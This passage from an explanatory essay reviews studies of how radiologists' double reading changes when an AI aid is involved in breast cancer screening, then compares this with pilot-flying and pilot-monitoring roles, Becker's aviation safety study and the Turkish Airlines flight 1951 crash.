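With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught before and caught 16 that they had missed before, a net loss of 23. The whole net loss arose before the discussions, which dropped 11 flagged cancers in each session. The discussions could not rescue a cancer that neither reader had flagged, because they covered only flagged examinations. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, describes the same limit. Resolving disagreements can correct an AI system's errors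 only when the human readers do not share them.

The AI mainly led readers to drop flags. Between the two sessions, they dropped 168 and added only six. Of the dropped flags, 111 were false alarms and 57 were on women with cancer. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain this imbalance, since it would add flags as well as remove them. The readers dropped flags most readily when the signs of cancer were subtle, which is where a second opinion should be most useful.

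However, the radiologists may have missed some of these cancers because they applied a stricter standard for recall, not because they failed to look. When half the women have cancer, readers become quick to flag anything doubtful, and without AI these radiologists wrongly recalled a third of the healthy women. With AI, they moved back toward the stricter standard it was set up to use in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. There, fewer false alarms could be worth a small loss in detection. The radiologists' average reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly, or only because they had seen the images before.

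The study had only three radiologists and a fixed order of sessions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It also didn't compare pairs with single readers, so pairs may still have lost fewer cancers than one person would have. But a blinded second reading followed by a discussion is about the most careful form of double reading, and it did not remove the AI's influence.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied second readers who could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI system. The second reader was always a radiologist and made the final decision. Across 1,760 double readings, the second readers removed 49% of the first reader's false alarms but found only 38% of the cancers the first reader had missed. Unlike a false alarm, a missed cancer has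 no mark for the second reader to check.

When the first answer was wrong, the second readers' odds of correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a radiologist. Most of this difference came from the AI's false alarms. The second readers also made more corrections when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human. But they wrongly dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked and none that a human first reader had marked. Sossavi and colleagues cite similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, where participants in consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to radiologists' flags.

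These results seem to conflict with those of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, whose readers moved toward the AI. One likely reason is that the two AI systems made different mistakes. The system in the 2026 study raised many false alarms, so readers had good reason to doubt its marks. The system in the 2024 study raised few, so readers were reassured when it marked nothing. Readers seem to learn to distrust an aid that often raises false alarms, but not one that is usually right and occasionally misses something.

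### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

On an airliner, the pilot flying handles the controls, and the pilot monitoring watches the flight path and what the pilot flying does. Either the captain or the co-pilot can take either role. Unlike a second reader in breast screening, the monitoring pilot is not meant to be independent. The monitoring pilot sees each action as it happens, so a mistake can be corrected quickly. But both pilots hear the same alerts and have most of the same information, so a misleading display can fool both, as in the Air Inter crash.

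The monitoring pilot also has to challenge a colleague, who is often senior. In *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, Becker (2024) analyzed serious safety events in commercial aviation from 2000 to 2020 and surveyed pilots. In most of the events, the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s, and it has persisted despite decades of training meant to encourage co-pilots to speak up. The surveyed pilots were generally reluctant to make what Becker calls hard interventions, such as taking over control.

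If captains and co-pilots fly about equally often, this pattern suggests that co-pilots monitor less effectively than captains, perhaps because of their lower status. But captains may also choose to fly in bad weather or at difficult airports, where more goes wrong regardless of who is monitoring. Becker judged that the pilots could have prevented nearly all the events, though this is easier to judge once the outcome is known. Most of the events happened in normal operation, with an airworthy aircraft and no emergency. The events include many kinds of mistakes, so they do not show how often monitoring pilots fail to challenge automation.

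The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in February 2009 shows that status is not the only obstacle. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 accident report, one of the Boeing 737's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, wrongly showed −8 feet when the aircraft was at almost 2,000 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced power to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot was using the other altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path, and the aircraft lost speed.

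The co-pilot was flying, and the captain, who was also his instructor, was monitoring. A third pilot sat behind them as an extra safeguard during the co-pilot's training. The displays showed the falling speed, the raised nose and the autothrottle's mode, but none of the three recognized the danger until the stall warning activated at about 460 feet. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

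The captain had the authority to intervene, so reluctance to challenge a superior can't explain why he did not act sooner. More likely, nothing seemed wrong at first. The aircraft had joined the descent path from above and needed to lose height and speed, so the pilots would have expected idle power. They were also still completing the landing checklist. All three pilots had the same reason to accept what the automation was doing, and little time to check it again once idle power was no longer appropriate.

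Neither Becker's data nor the simulator experiments with professional crews compared a lone pilot's automation errors with a crew's on the same flights. An airline could collect much of the missing evidence in flight simulators by making an automated system fail without an alert during routine training, then recording which pilot noticed first, whether that pilot spoke up, and how long the crew took to act. Some pilots would also have to fly the same scenarios alone, because the crew results by themselves would not show how much the second pilot contributes.
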